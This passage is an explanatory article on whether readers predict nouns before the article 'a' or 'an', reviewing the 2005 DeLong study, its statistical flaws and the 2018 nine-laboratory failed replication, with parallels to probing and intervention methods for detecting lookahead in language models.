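# Predicting a noun before "a" or "an": the failed replication in human readers and its lessons for detecting lookahead in language models

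## How prediction is measured in readers and in language models

In the study of language, prediction means that some information about a word is already active before the word arrives. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have argued for decades over whether readers predict specific words. More recently, researchers who examine the inner workings of language models (the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time) have begun asking much the same question about the models. Neither group can observe a predicted word directly. Psycholinguists have to infer it from small voltages measured on the scalp, and model researchers from thousands of numbers inside the model, which they can read but which have no labels.

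*Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) reviews why most researchers long doubted that readers predict words. A sentence can continue in indefinitely many ways, and most ordinary text only weakly constrains the next word, so a reader who kept guessing would often be wrong and might do better to wait. Opinion began to shift in the late 1990s, partly because readers who cannot name the next word can often still narrow it down, for example to a verb.

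### Cloze probability and the N400

A word's predictability is usually measured by its cloze probability. People read the beginning of a sentence and continue it with whatever comes to mind first, and a word's cloze probability is the share of them who continue with that word. In *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (DeLong, Urbach and Kutas, 2005), 86% of volunteers given the fragment "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" continued with "a". Of those who saw the fragment with "a" already in place, 89% continued with "kite". "An airplane" would also make sense, but few people think of it.

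The two percentages measure different things. The percentage for "a" includes everyone who wrote "a", whether they were thinking of a kite, a big red kite or a model plane. The percentage for "kite" depends on the article already being there. Both describe what a group of people write when they have time to think, which may differ from what any one of them expects while reading.

Researchers follow reading as it happens by recording voltages from electrodes on the scalp. An event-related potential is the pattern of voltage over a short period timed from an event, here a word appearing on a screen. A single recording is noisy, so experimenters average over many words and many readers, or fit a statistical model to all the single recordings together. *Category Mistakes Electrified*, a paper on how the brain responds to anomalous sentences, explains that the recurring waves are usually named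 for their direction and timing. The N400, for example, is a negative deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. It is strongest over the middle and back of the head.

Every word in a sentence produces an N400, and the wave is smaller when the word is easier to process. It tracks cloze probability closely: DeLong and colleagues cite earlier work with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two for nouns. (Because the wave is negative, a smaller N400 means a more positive voltage. The same relation can therefore appear as a positive or a negative correlation, depending on which of the two a paper counts.)

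Experimenters measure N400 amplitude as the average voltage between roughly 200 and 500 milliseconds after the word. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* that this average also includes any other brain activity that overlaps with the N400 in time and place. This will matter later, when the effects in dispute are very small.

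### Why the noun cannot settle the question

"Kite" produces a smaller N400 than "airplane" in the breezy-day sentence. On the pre-activation account, this is because the context had already activated some of the word's features, such as its meaning, before readers reached it. *Strong Prediction*, a 2024 paper on the N400, describes the reasoning: features that are already active don't need to be activated again when the word appears, so the response is smaller.

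But the same result could occur if the reader predicted nothing. Readers also have to integrate each word, which means fitting it into its context after it appears. A kite fits a boy and a breezy day better than an airplane does, so "kite" may become easier only once the reader has seen it. Prediction and integration both imply a smaller wave at the same word, and a strong correlation with cloze does not help to choose between them, because the words people think of first also tend to fit best.

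Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable effects of prediction and integration during language comprehension*, tried to separate the effects of predictability and plausibility statistically. They used recordings from 334 people reading 80 sentences of this type, and asked other volunteers to rate the plausibility of the events described from 1 to 7. Sentences with the more predictable nouns averaged 5.9 and those with the less predictable nouns 3.8, so plausibility varied along with predictability. When the analysis included both measures, predictability affected the voltage from about 200 milliseconds after the noun, and the effect peaked at around 330. Plausibility affected the voltage from about 350 to about 650 milliseconds.

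That pattern suggests that the N400 at a noun reflects both activation and integration. But the team had not registered this analysis in advance, and they caution that cloze probability may partly reflect integration and plausibility may partly reflect activation. The N400 at the noun is therefore poor evidence of whether a word was active before it appeared.

### The article before the noun

Measuring before the noun avoids this problem, because readers cannot integrate a word they have not yet seen. The experimenter needs an earlier word to which readers respond differently depending on the noun they expect.

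The English indefinite article is such a word. Speakers use "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, regardless of spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". So in the breezy-day sentence, "kite" can come right after "a" but not right after "an".

If a reader who has reached "fly" already expects "kite", down to its first sound, then "an" conflicts with that expectation, and the brain should respond to it differently than to "a". A reader who simply waits for the noun has no reason to find "an" harder than "a" in this sentence in particular, because the two articles mean the same thing, both are grammatical at that point, and neither makes the sentence nonsensical. The test appealed to DeLong and colleagues because it avoids a problem with comparing nouns, which differ in meaning, so that difference could always explain the brain's response instead of prediction.

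The articles differ in length and frequency, and "a" might be easier to process for that reason alone. Experimenters can test this by including sentences that lead readers to expect "an". If "a" is merely the easier word, it will have an advantage in every context. If expectation matters, the response should depend on the cloze probability of whichever article appears, and experimenters can check whether it changes gradually with that probability. From here on, "article effect" means a relation of this kind between an article's cloze probability and the brain response to that article.

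Experiments in Spanish and Dutch had already used similar logic with grammatical gender, where an article or adjective has to agree with the noun that follows. But a reader could anticipate a noun's gender without anticipating its sound, whereas the choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the sound of the next word. An effect at the article would therefore support the stronger conclusion that readers activate the form of a coming word as well as its meaning and grammar. DeLong and colleagues reported this effect in 2005, but Nieuwland and colleagues failed to reproduce it in a 2018 study across nine laboratories.

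Whichever result is right, the test has a weakness, because the article agrees with the next word, which may not be the noun. Nieuwland and colleagues note that the sentence could continue "an old kite". A reader who sees "an" can rule out "kite" as the next word, but not as the thing the boy is flying.

Another, more direct approach skips the article and searches the brain signal for traces of the coming word. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, represented each word of a story as a vector, a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning. They could use a word's vector to predict listeners' brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

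This pattern may well have a cause other than pre-activation. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found the same pattern in two further sets of recordings. They then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain data with either the vectors of the words being spoken at each moment or the acoustics of the speech. Neither can make predictions, but the apparent traces of future words remained, and in most of the comparisons they were again stronger for predictable words.

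This happens because neighbouring words are correlated. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so an analysis that starts from "Holmes" can recover information about "Sherlock", the word the brain was processing at the time. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls this way of getting the result a "mirage". Evidence of prediction must be measured before the word appears, but a signal can precede a word and correlate with it without being a prediction of it. The same problem arises when researchers look for future words inside a language model.

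### What researchers can measure inside a language model

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which gives a next-token distribution. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The next-token distribution is roughly comparable to cloze probability, and a researcher can read it directly. But the model's probabilities for "a" and "an" after "to fly" reveal little about whether it represents "kite" in advance, because "a" is much more common than "an" in English and a model could favour it without representing anything further ahead.

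Between the input and these probabilities lies a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has its own vector of numbers, called the hidden state. In the notation of *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), with h for the hidden state at the last layer and the latest position, the final step is

P(next token) = softmax(W h + b)

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned in training, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Nothing in this formula requires h to contain information about later words. Nothing prevents it either.

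Lookahead is an internal representation of a word, or of some property of a word, that the model will produce after the next token. The next token itself does not count, because every language model is trained to predict it. If a model is processing "fly" and will continue with "a kite", a representation of "kite" at that point is lookahead, while a representation of "a" is ordinary next-token prediction.

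Hidden states cannot literally contain information from the future. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that in a deterministic model the input fixes everything that follows, so anything in a hidden state could in principle be worked out from the prompt. The breeze and the boy already point to a kite. Researchers want to know whether the model has computed this by the time it reaches "fly", and whether it uses the result.

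The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes to predict, from a hidden state at the end of the first line, the rhyme word that the model would write at the end of the second. If a probe succeeds on examples outside its training data, the information was available in the hidden state. But a flexible probe can produce the answer itself, by memorising its training labels or by reconstructing the answer from traces of the prompt, much as the analysis of the brain data could recover "Sherlock" from "Holmes".

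A researcher using a probe decides beforehand what to look for. With features, an algorithm first breaks the activations into components, and people then try to label them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders for this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to approximate the output of one block of the model. It takes the block's input x, computes a list z = f(Ax + c) in which nearly every entry is zero, and reconstructs the block's output as Bz + d. Training sets the matrices A and B and the vectors c and d, while f is a fixed function. Each entry of z is a feature. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the vocabulary items it makes more likely. For example, they label a feature "accountant" if it responds to text about accountants and raises the probability of "accountant". These labels are human interpretations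 and can be wrong.

Researchers can test such an interpretation by changing an activation while the model is running and comparing the output with that of an undisturbed run. They can set a feature to zero, multiply it, add a chosen direction to the hidden state (steering), or replace a hidden state with one from a different prompt (activation patching). Any of these interventions can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the word in question, so a control is essential. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, repeated their interventions on randomly selected features. Studies that use scalp recordings have no comparable test, because experimenters cannot remove "kite" from a reader's mind and check whether the response to "an" changes.

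### Three claims of different strength

These tools support quite different claims, and papers have used the word "planning" for more than one of them.

The weakest claim is that a probe or similar method can decode a future word from the model's hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

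A stronger claim is that the representation causes the later word. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning. If researchers delete the representation of "kite" at the word "fly", the model should then produce "kite" less often or not at all. Decoding a word from a hidden state is not enough to show that the state causes it. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families, but when they swapped the hidden state at that position, the rhyme changed substantially in only one model.

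The strongest claim, backward planning, adds that the representation also shapes the words in between so that the future word will fit. When a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a representation of Austin at "Texas" might well cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. It probably has no influence on "is", which would follow whatever the capital was. In "a kite", the article depends on the noun, so the old test for readers is useful for models too. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise treats an effect on the intermediate tokens as a consequence of planning, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes accounts that require this effect as the stronger causal ones.

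Sion argues that a probe's failure to find a representation does not establish that the model lacks it, because the result is limited to that probe and the cases it was tried on.

In experiments with human readers, the experimenter supplies "a" or "an", and the reader's brain response may reveal an expectation about the noun. An effect at the article would be evidence that something about the noun was active early, so it is closest to the claim about decoding. A language model chooses the article itself, and researchers can test the claim about backward planning directly by altering the model's representation of the noun and checking whether the article changes.

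## The 2005 experiment on "a" and "an"

DeLong and colleagues wrote 80 sentence beginnings and gave each one two sensible continuations, one that people tend to think of and one that they rarely do. For the sentence about the breezy day, these were "a kite" and "an airplane". Each continuation also appeared with its role reversed, so "an airplane" was the likelier ending of another sentence. Every reader saw "a" and "an" equally often.

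Thirty volunteers supplied the cloze probabilities of the articles, which ranged from 0 to 96%. Thirty-two other people, all native English speakers, then read 80 sentences each while 26 electrodes recorded the voltage on their scalps. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the readers only had to understand them and answer an occasional yes/no question. No sentence was ungrammatical or absurd, so readers had no reason to take an unlikely article as a sign that something odd was coming. The experimenters measured the N400 to each article and noun between 200 and 500 milliseconds after it appeared.

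More expected articles produced smaller N400s. At Cz, the electrode on the crown of the head, the correlation between cloze and voltage was 0.68 for articles and 0.79 for nouns. (DeLong and colleagues printed both with a minus sign, while Nieuwland and colleagues count the same relation as positive.) For articles, the correlation varied from 0.19 to 0.72 across the scalp and was strongest over the middle and back of the head, as it was for nouns. DeLong and colleagues took this pattern as evidence that the correlation was not a chance result of testing 26 electrodes. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same signal, so a chance correlation would also form a cluster, though not necessarily in that place.

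They concluded that readers predict words before the words arrive, and that these predictions include a word's form. They also concluded that prediction is graded, meaning that readers activate possible words more or less strongly according to their probability, rather than waiting to activate one word until it is nearly certain.

No earlier experiment had supported all of this at once, and the paper became very influential. Nieuwland and colleagues counted 766 citations by the time of their own study and list several authoritative reviews that cite the paper as decisive evidence. Theorists also used it to argue that readers predict with the same system they use for speaking, because it seemed to show that people activate sounds while reading silently.

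### From 2,560 trials to ten points

Because of how the data were analyzed, the correlation of 0.68 does not describe how closely the brain's response to an article follows its cloze probability.

Thirty-two readers each read 80 sentences, which produced 2,560 responses to articles. The experimenters discarded about a tenth of these because of eye movements and other interference. They sorted the articles into ten bins by cloze probability, from 0–10% to 90–100%. Within each bin, they averaged each reader's voltages, then averaged across readers. For each electrode, they calculated an ordinary correlation between the ten averaged voltages and the average cloze probabilities of the bins.

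At the best electrode, cloze accounted for 52% of the variance among ten averages. Averaging had already removed most of the variation between single responses.

An invented example gives an idea of the difference. Suppose the voltage really is 2 microvolts higher after a fully expected article than after a completely unexpected one, and that the trials fall evenly across the ten bins. Expectation then spreads the voltages by a standard deviation of s = 0.57 microvolts. Suppose also that unrelated brain activity and electrical noise add random variation with a standard deviation of σ = 10 microvolts on every trial. If each point in the correlation is an average of n trials, the expected correlation is roughly

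r = s / √(s² + σ²/n)

| Trials behind each point | Noise left in each point | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 10 µV | 0.06 |
| 256 (2,560 trials in ten bins) | 0.63 µV | 0.68 |
| 1,024 (four times as many readers) | 0.31 µV | 0.88 |

Cloze explains about 0.3% of the variance in the first row, nearly half in the second, and more than three quarters in the third, although the underlying brain responses are the same in all three. Averaging is a legitimate way to find a small signal in noise, but it is a mistake to read the resulting correlation as the strength of the relation.

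A correlation over ten points is also unstable. If someone repeated the invented experiment many times with the same real effect and fresh noise, most of the correlations would fall between 0.3 and 0.9. If there was no effect, one experiment in twenty would still produce a correlation beyond 0.63 in either direction, and 0.68 is not far above that. For the published value, Nieuwland and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.92. The interval is wide because there are so few points. The transformed correlation z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points, here 10, however many trials each point summarizes.

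Even this interval assumes that the ten points are equally reliable, and they were not. According to Nieuwland and colleagues, the lowest bin held 37.5% of the data and the highest about 4%. *Why the A/AN prediction effect may be hard to replicate* (Ito, Martin and Nieuwland, 2017) counts 58 articles in the lowest bin and 7 in the highest, which would mean 928 trials and 112 trials if none were lost. If the noise were the same as in the invented example, the average for the highest bin would be almost three times as uncertain as that for the lowest. The correlation gives both bins equal weight, and a point at the end of a line influences its slope more than one in the middle.

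### Why readers and sentences have to be in the model

Averaging across readers also hides the differences between them, which makes false positives more likely. Suppose, in another invented example, that cloze has no effect on the article's N400 on average, but the voltage rises with cloze in some people and falls in others. The slopes have a standard deviation of 3 microvolts between people. In any group of 32 readers, the slopes will not cancel exactly, and their average will typically be about half a microvolt above or below zero.

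That tilt shifts all ten points in a straight-line pattern, so it adds nothing to the scatter around the fitted line. The significance test calculates the slope's uncertainty from that scatter alone, so a peculiarity of these 32 people gets counted as an effect of cloze. With the noise assumed earlier, the test would give a false positive in about one experiment in ten instead of one in twenty, and more often if people differ more.

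Sentences also vary, and the highest bin had only seven articles, so one or two that followed an unusual word could shift its average. Recruiting more readers would not fix this, because they would all see the same sentences. Ito and colleagues point out that, strictly, the analysis supports no conclusion beyond the particular people and items in the experiment.

The usual remedy is a linear mixed-effects model, which uses every trial and estimates the variation between people and between sentences at the same time. In simplified form,

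voltage = a + aᵣ + aₛ + (b + bᵣ + bₛ) × cloze + noise

where a is the overall level, b is the average effect of cloze, and the terms marked r and s are the deviations of a particular reader and a particular sentence. The test then asks whether b is large compared with the amount by which readers and sentences differ in their slopes. Such models were not yet routine in this kind of research in 2005, so the choice of a simpler analysis was hardly eccentric, but it leaves the published p-value too optimistic.

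Even a reliable correlation would not establish the third conclusion, that prediction is graded, or show that readers activate a word with 10% cloze twice as strongly as one with 5%. The ten averages would form the same slope if readers either fully expected "kite" or did not expect it at all, and fully expected it more often in some sentences than in others. Ito and colleagues add that a difference between a cluster of high-cloze articles and a cluster of low-cloze ones could also produce the correlation.

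### What the published paper left out

Much of what is now known about the experiment comes from DeLong's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Electrophysiological explorations of linguistic pre-activation and its consequences during online sentence processing*, and from correspondence twelve years after the experiment was published.

According to Nieuwland and colleagues, the thesis contains a second analysis of the same recordings that treats cloze as two categories, expected and unexpected, instead of a continuous scale. The difference between expected and unexpected articles was not significant, and the 2005 paper did not mention this test. The paper did plot the average waves for articles above and below 50% cloze, and they visibly differ, but it did not test that difference.

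There is a reasonable defence of this. Splitting a continuous measure into two groups discards information, so a weak effect could appear in the correlation but not in the comparison, and the paper's argument was about gradation from the start. A later experiment, reported in another chapter of DeLong's thesis, weakens this defence. According to Ito and colleagues, it included the same sentences among others, but the correlation was not significant while the two-category comparison was. If either result can count as a success, the chance of a false positive is between 5% and almost 10%, depending on how closely the two tests agree. Ito and colleagues could not tell which analysis DeLong and her co-authors had planned or carried out first.

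A third experiment in the thesis presented words faster, one every 300 milliseconds, and again did not produce the correlation. DeLong and colleagues later pointed to a marginally significant gradient in 11 experienced readers when they used the noun's cloze probability instead of the article's. Ito and colleagues object that reading experience is a continuous measure and that the less experienced readers showed a trend in the opposite direction. DeLong's own summary of the thesis is more positive, describing predictive processing as generalising "to a large extent" across reading rates.

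In all, Nieuwland and colleagues know of at least three unpublished data sets from the same group in which the correlation between article cloze and the N400 was not significant. These matter even if nobody hid them deliberately. Someone reading the journals in 2010 would have found a single, clearly successful experiment, when there had already been several attempts and most had failed to find the significant correlation that made the first one famous.

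The paper also does not mention baseline correction. Scalp voltage drifts slowly, so experimenters commonly subtract the average voltage over a short period before a word to avoid mistaking drift for a response to the word. In March 2017, DeLong told Nieuwland's team that the group had used a 500-millisecond baseline. At two words per second, that covers the entire time from the onset of the previous word to the onset of the article.

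This omission matters because the size of a small effect can depend on the baseline the analyst subtracts. Ito and colleagues point to a 2012 paper in which DeLong and others plotted the 2005 recordings with a longer stretch of time before the article. In that plot, the waves for expected and unexpected articles separated before the article appeared. A response to a word cannot begin before the word, so at least part of the later difference may be drift.

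The paper also did not mention filler sentences, which experimenters mix in to disguise what they are testing. Without fillers, readers might notice that every sentence contains an article followed by a likely or an unlikely noun, and start guessing the nouns on purpose. DeLong and colleagues did not state until 2017 that the experiment had included fillers.

### Attempts to repeat the effect before 2018

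Martin, Thierry and colleagues (2013) published the only claim of a replication in this period, in *Bilinguals reading in their second language do not predict upcoming words*. They compared native English speakers with Spanish speakers who had learned English later in life. Unexpected articles produced a larger N400 than expected ones in the native speakers but not in the bilinguals. Martin and colleagues concluded that people predict less in a second language.

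The native speakers' result looks like the 2005 one, but the experiments were quite different. Martin and colleagues let participants read the beginning of each sentence as a block for as long as they liked, then showed the rest word by word, with the critical noun always last. They compared expected with unexpected articles and did not test for a gradient. They also measured each electrode against the average of all electrodes, whereas most N400 research uses the mastoids, the bones behind the ears. The choice of reference changes where on the scalp an effect appears. Their effect was absent at the back of the head, where an N400 effect is usually largest.

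In *How robust are prediction effects in language comprehension?*, which first appeared online in October 2016, Ito, Martin and Nieuwland (2017) tried to reproduce these findings. (This is Andrea Martin, not Clara Martin of the 2013 study.) They adapted 64 of the sentences, such as "As it's rainy, it's better to go out with…", which continued with either "an umbrella" or "a raincoat". The likely articles had an average cloze probability of 75% and the unlikely ones 15%. Native speakers found both endings plausible, rating the likely ones 4.6 out of 5 and the unlikely ones 4.4.

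Their first experiment, with 23 native speakers and 21 bilinguals, showed one word every 500 milliseconds, the rate reported in the 2013 paper. That paper's first author then told them the actual rate had been one word every 700 milliseconds, so they repeated the experiment at that rate with 23 new people in each group.

At the faster rate, the voltage was about 0.7 microvolts more negative for unexpected articles, which just missed significance (p = 0.06). A mixed-effects analysis of the same trials found nothing close to a significant effect. At the slower rate, where readers have more time to predict, the difference shrank to about 0.1 microvolts. Switching to the EEG reference that Martin and colleagues had used did not change the conclusion. The nouns served as a positive control, and native speakers showed the expected N400 effect at both rates, while bilinguals showed it only at the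 slower rate.

Ito and colleagues suggested that the original effect might arise only when an experiment encourages readers to attend to the articles, in which case it would be weak evidence about ordinary reading. They did not conclude that the effect was false.

### The exchange of 2017

DeLong, Urbach and Kutas replied with a commentary titled "Is there a replication crisis? Perhaps. Is this an example? No". In their rebuttal, Ito and colleagues quote the commentary as saying that their paper made "no substantive contribution" to the question of when prediction matters, and that its readers would "be led into serious error". The tone was unusually harsh, but several of the objections were substantial.

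One objection concerned the positive control, the effect at the noun. The bilinguals in the first experiment had shown no such effect, although earlier studies had found one in second-language readers at a similar speed. DeLong and colleagues argued that if the recordings could not detect an effect at the noun, a missing effect at the article meant little. Ito and colleagues replied that the earlier studies had compared sensible words with anomalous ones, a much stronger contrast than that between two plausible nouns. They also analysed the native speakers separately and still found no significant article effect (p = 0.23). This answers the objection for the native speakers, whose noun effect was clear, but the bilinguals' results at the faster rate remain uninformative about articles.

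DeLong and colleagues also objected that comparing two categories was a poor test of a graded relation. Ito and colleagues responded by fitting a mixed-effects model to all the native speakers' trials, with cloze as a continuous measure. The estimated effect across the full range of cloze, from 0 to 100%, was 0.28 microvolts, with a standard error of 0.23 and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. The effect was in the predicted direction but not significant. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with a small one that 46 readers were too few to detect.

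In one Bayesian analysis, Ito and colleagues found that their data were 8 to 14 times more likely, depending on the region of the scalp, if there was no effect than if the effect was as large as Martin and colleagues had reported. This is evidence against an effect of that size, but it is little evidence about a smaller one. Ito and colleagues also urge caution because the two studies used different reference electrodes. In another analysis, they estimated the effect at 0.27 microvolts, with an 89% probability that it was positive. They took their starting assumptions from the nine-laboratory study, then available as a preprint, so this was not independent evidence. When they filtered out slow drift and updated those assumptions, the estimate fell to 0.12 microvolts. They also found a similar trend of 0.13 microvolts between 200 and 100 milliseconds before the article appeared.

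The sharpest disagreement was over the fillers. In the experiments of Ito and colleagues, 120 of the 224 sentences were implausible, and DeLong and colleagues argued that so many could change how people read. Ito and colleagues had written in their original paper that such sentences might interfere with prediction. In their rebuttal, they questioned the fillers that DeLong and colleagues now described as plausible, which seemed to come from a set that included "Instructors evaluate grapes by giving them a test". Slightly altered versions of these sentences had received an average plausibility rating of 2.2 out of 5 in another study. Neither group had varied the fillers while keeping everything else the same, so neither could show that the fillers made the difference.

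This exchange also could not fully settle whether the 2005 effect was real, because Ito and colleagues had set out to repeat the experiment by Martin and colleagues, with different sentences, a different task history and, at first, the wrong timing. A supporter of the original finding could attribute the failure to any of these. Ruling them out required running the 2005 experiment with its own sentences and procedure, and with enough readers to distinguish a small effect from none.

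## The replication in nine laboratories

In November 2015, Mante Nieuwland told DeLong and colleagues that he wanted to attempt a direct replication and asked for all their materials, including the comprehension questions and cloze norms. They sent him the 80 sentences. Nieuwland and colleagues ran the experiment at nine British universities and published the results in the journal *eLife* in April 2018.

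The nine laboratories tested 356 native speakers of English and analysed the 334 who had enough clean recordings. Each laboratory contributed between 32 and 42 of these readers, so even the smallest group was as large as the one in the 2005 experiment. The researchers switched the sentences to British spelling and made a few other small changes. They also collected new cloze probabilities from students in Edinburgh, using 44 students for the articles and 60 for the nouns, and the results were close to the American ones. The average article had a cloze probability of 41%, compared with 36% in 2005.

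Words appeared at the original rate of two per second. In four laboratories, a programming error left the screen blank 80 milliseconds too long after the critical articles and nouns. The error can't have affected the response to the article, because the extra delay began 500 milliseconds after the article appeared, just as the measurement ended.

### The two planned analyses

The team publicly registered two analyses in advance, so that they could not try many and report whichever one worked.

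In one analysis, the team repeated the 2005 method separately for each laboratory. They subtracted no baseline because the 2005 paper had not mentioned one. At Cz, the electrode at the crown of the head, the nine correlations for the articles ranged from −0.72 to 0.23, and seven were negative, the opposite of the 2005 result. No laboratory found a significant positive correlation over the middle and back of the head. One found a significant positive correlation at a few electrodes at the left front, and two found significant negative correlations.

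The results for the nouns were much closer to those of 2005. All nine correlations at Cz were positive, and six laboratories found significant ones over the middle or back of the head. The other three missed an effect that was clearly present in their recordings, since the team's other analysis found it in all nine. In their published comments, the reviewers for *eLife* noted that such failures are unsurprising with only ten points, even if the effect is real.

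The other planned analysis pooled the roughly 26,000 article trials from all nine laboratories in a mixed-effects model, which allowed for differences between readers and between sentences. For each trial, the team averaged the voltage over six electrodes at the middle and back of the head, from 200 to 500 milliseconds after the article appeared. They then subtracted the average voltage over the 100 milliseconds before it.

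The table gives the results, along with two exploratory analyses that the team added later. Each slope is the change in voltage between a word that nobody expects and one that everybody expects.

| Analysis | Slope (µV) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, 100 ms baseline (planned) | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Article, 500 ms baseline | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Before the article appears | 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.39 | 0.18 |
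| Noun, 100 ms baseline (planned) | 2.22 | 1.76 to 2.69 | <0.001 |

The article slope was in the predicted direction, but it was less than a seventh the size of the noun slope and not significant. Neither slope differed significantly between laboratories.

These slopes are hard to compare with the 2005 result because DeLong and colleagues had published correlations rather than slopes. Nieuwland's team estimated the 2005 slopes by eye from the published graphs, at 1.25 microvolts for articles and about 3.75 for nouns. They had asked DeLong and colleagues for the results of a mixed-effects reanalysis of the 2005 data, but were refused permission to use it. Other researchers had asked for the data itself. In a letter of April 2017, posted in a comment under *One team's struggle to publish a replication attempt, part 3* (Nieuwland, 2018), the original laboratory explained that its software had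 averaged the single trials without storing them. It said recovering them would take a lot of work, but offered access to the raw recordings and the programs.

If the estimates from the graphs are roughly right, the noun effect shrank by about 40% in the replication and the article effect by more than three quarters. The interval for the article effect includes both zero and half a microvolt, and all of it lies well below 1.25 microvolts.

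### What the Bayes factors compare

A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Nieuwland and colleagues calculated Bayes factors from the binned correlations, comparing no correlation with a correlation of the size reported in 2005. For the articles at Cz, the data were 77 times more likely if there was no correlation. At some other electrodes the factor reached 154. For the nouns at Cz, the data were more than 10,000 times more likely if the correlation was like the original one.

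The calculation behind the factor of 77 compared only two possibilities, no effect and a large effect. Data from a small real effect may well fit no effect better than a large one, so the factor is not strong evidence that the article effect is zero.

The same data can be strong evidence against the original estimate and weak evidence for a small effect. Suppose the estimated slope of 0.29 microvolts has normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.19. That estimate would be about 100,000 times more likely if the true slope were zero than if it were 1.25, the original estimate. It would also be about three times more likely if the true slope were 0.29 than if it were zero. This second comparison is the most favourable one possible for a real effect, because 0.29 is the value that fits the data best.

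Nieuwland and colleagues' own Bayesian analysis of the single trials favoured zero by a factor of only 2.83 with the 100-millisecond baseline and 7.47 with the 500-millisecond one, much less decisive than the factor of 77. These results also depend on the alternative hypothesis, a broad range of effects centred on 1.25 microvolts. Much of that range was incompatible with the data, which made zero look better by comparison. If the alternative had been a narrow range of small positive effects, the factor could have favoured an effect.

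Nieuwland's team appropriately concluded that the effect is probably positive but far smaller than the one reported in 2005. Vasishth (2017), in *Nieuwland et al replication attempts of DeLong at al. 2005*, had reached a similar estimate from the preprint by estimating the effect separately for each laboratory and combining the results in a meta-analysis. The average was equivalent to about 0.3 microvolts over the full range of cloze, with a 94% probability of being positive, and he argued that one could not really call this a failure to replicate.

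Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a replication. The results from the nine laboratories weakly support the original finding if a replication only has to find an effect in the same direction, but they are strong evidence against it if the effect also has to be about the same size. Vasishth's 94% also relies on the assumption that the article caused the slope, and Nieuwland pointed out to him that a similar pattern was visible before the article appeared.

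### The controls and the placebo test

The noun effect makes it unlikely that faulty equipment or inattentive readers caused the null result. The recordings were good enough to detect a response to cloze, and the readers had processed the sentences well enough to produce one.

The team also tested whether these readers were sensitive to the choice between "a" and "an". After the main experiment, they read 80 more sentences in which the same nouns followed either a correct or an incorrect article, as in "David found a/an apple". Ungrammatical words often produce a P600, a positive wave that begins about half a second after the word. Nouns after the wrong article produced this wave in every laboratory, and the difference from nouns after the correct article was significant (p < 0.001).

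So the readers knew the rule and noticed when a sentence broke it. These controls are better than most, but they can't show that the experiment would have detected a very small effect. The noun effect is more than seven times the estimated article effect, and a grammatical error is much more noticeable than a slightly unexpected article. And because the P600 occurs at the noun, when the reader has seen both words, it doesn't show that the reader could have applied the rule before seeing the noun.

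As a placebo test, Nieuwland's team ran the mixed-effects analysis on the voltage from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the article. Readers about to see "a" and readers about to see "an" had read the same words by then, so the article could not have affected the voltage. Yet the slope was 0.16 microvolts, a little over half the slope found after the article.

The baseline may explain much of this. The planned analysis set the average voltage in the last 100 milliseconds before the article to zero on every trial. If the voltage in that period happened to fall slightly as cloze rose, subtracting it would add a slight upward slope everywhere else, both before and after the article. A longer baseline would be less affected by such a chance slope. Using the full 500 milliseconds should reduce the article slope by about four fifths of the 0.16 slope in the first 400 milliseconds, because the last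 100 already average zero. That would take the article slope from 0.29 to about 0.16, and the actual reanalysis gave 0.14.

The placebo slope was not significant either, so it does not prove that there was an effect before the article or that the later slope is entirely an artefact. But it does show that this analysis can produce a slope of about that size when the article cannot be the cause. When Vasishth repeated his meta-analysis on the period before the article, he found an average about two thirds as large as in his original analysis, with an 88% probability of being positive, which makes the original 94% much less convincing.

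A commenter on Vasishth's post suggested that the earlier slope might be more than noise. Voltages change slowly over the course of a sentence, and they change differently when the sentence strongly constrains what comes next. Such a change would be a response to the sentence so far and would not show that readers react to the article. The commenter proposed comparing the more expected article with the less expected one after the same beginning, so that any difference between sentences would cancel out. At the request of the *eLife* reviewers, the team divided the articles into high-cloze and low-cloze groups, though not sentence by sentence, and found weaker evidence for an effect than in the analysis that used the exact cloze values.

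### How small an effect could these experiments detect?

The planned analysis gives a rough idea of how precise the 2005 experiment could have been. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error of the article slope was

SE = (0.67 + 0.08) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.19 µV

Suppose that the 2005 recordings were as noisy as the British ones, that someone had analysed them with the same model, and that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of readers. With 32 readers instead of 334, it would have been

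SE₃₂ = 0.19 × √(334/32) ≈ 0.62 µV

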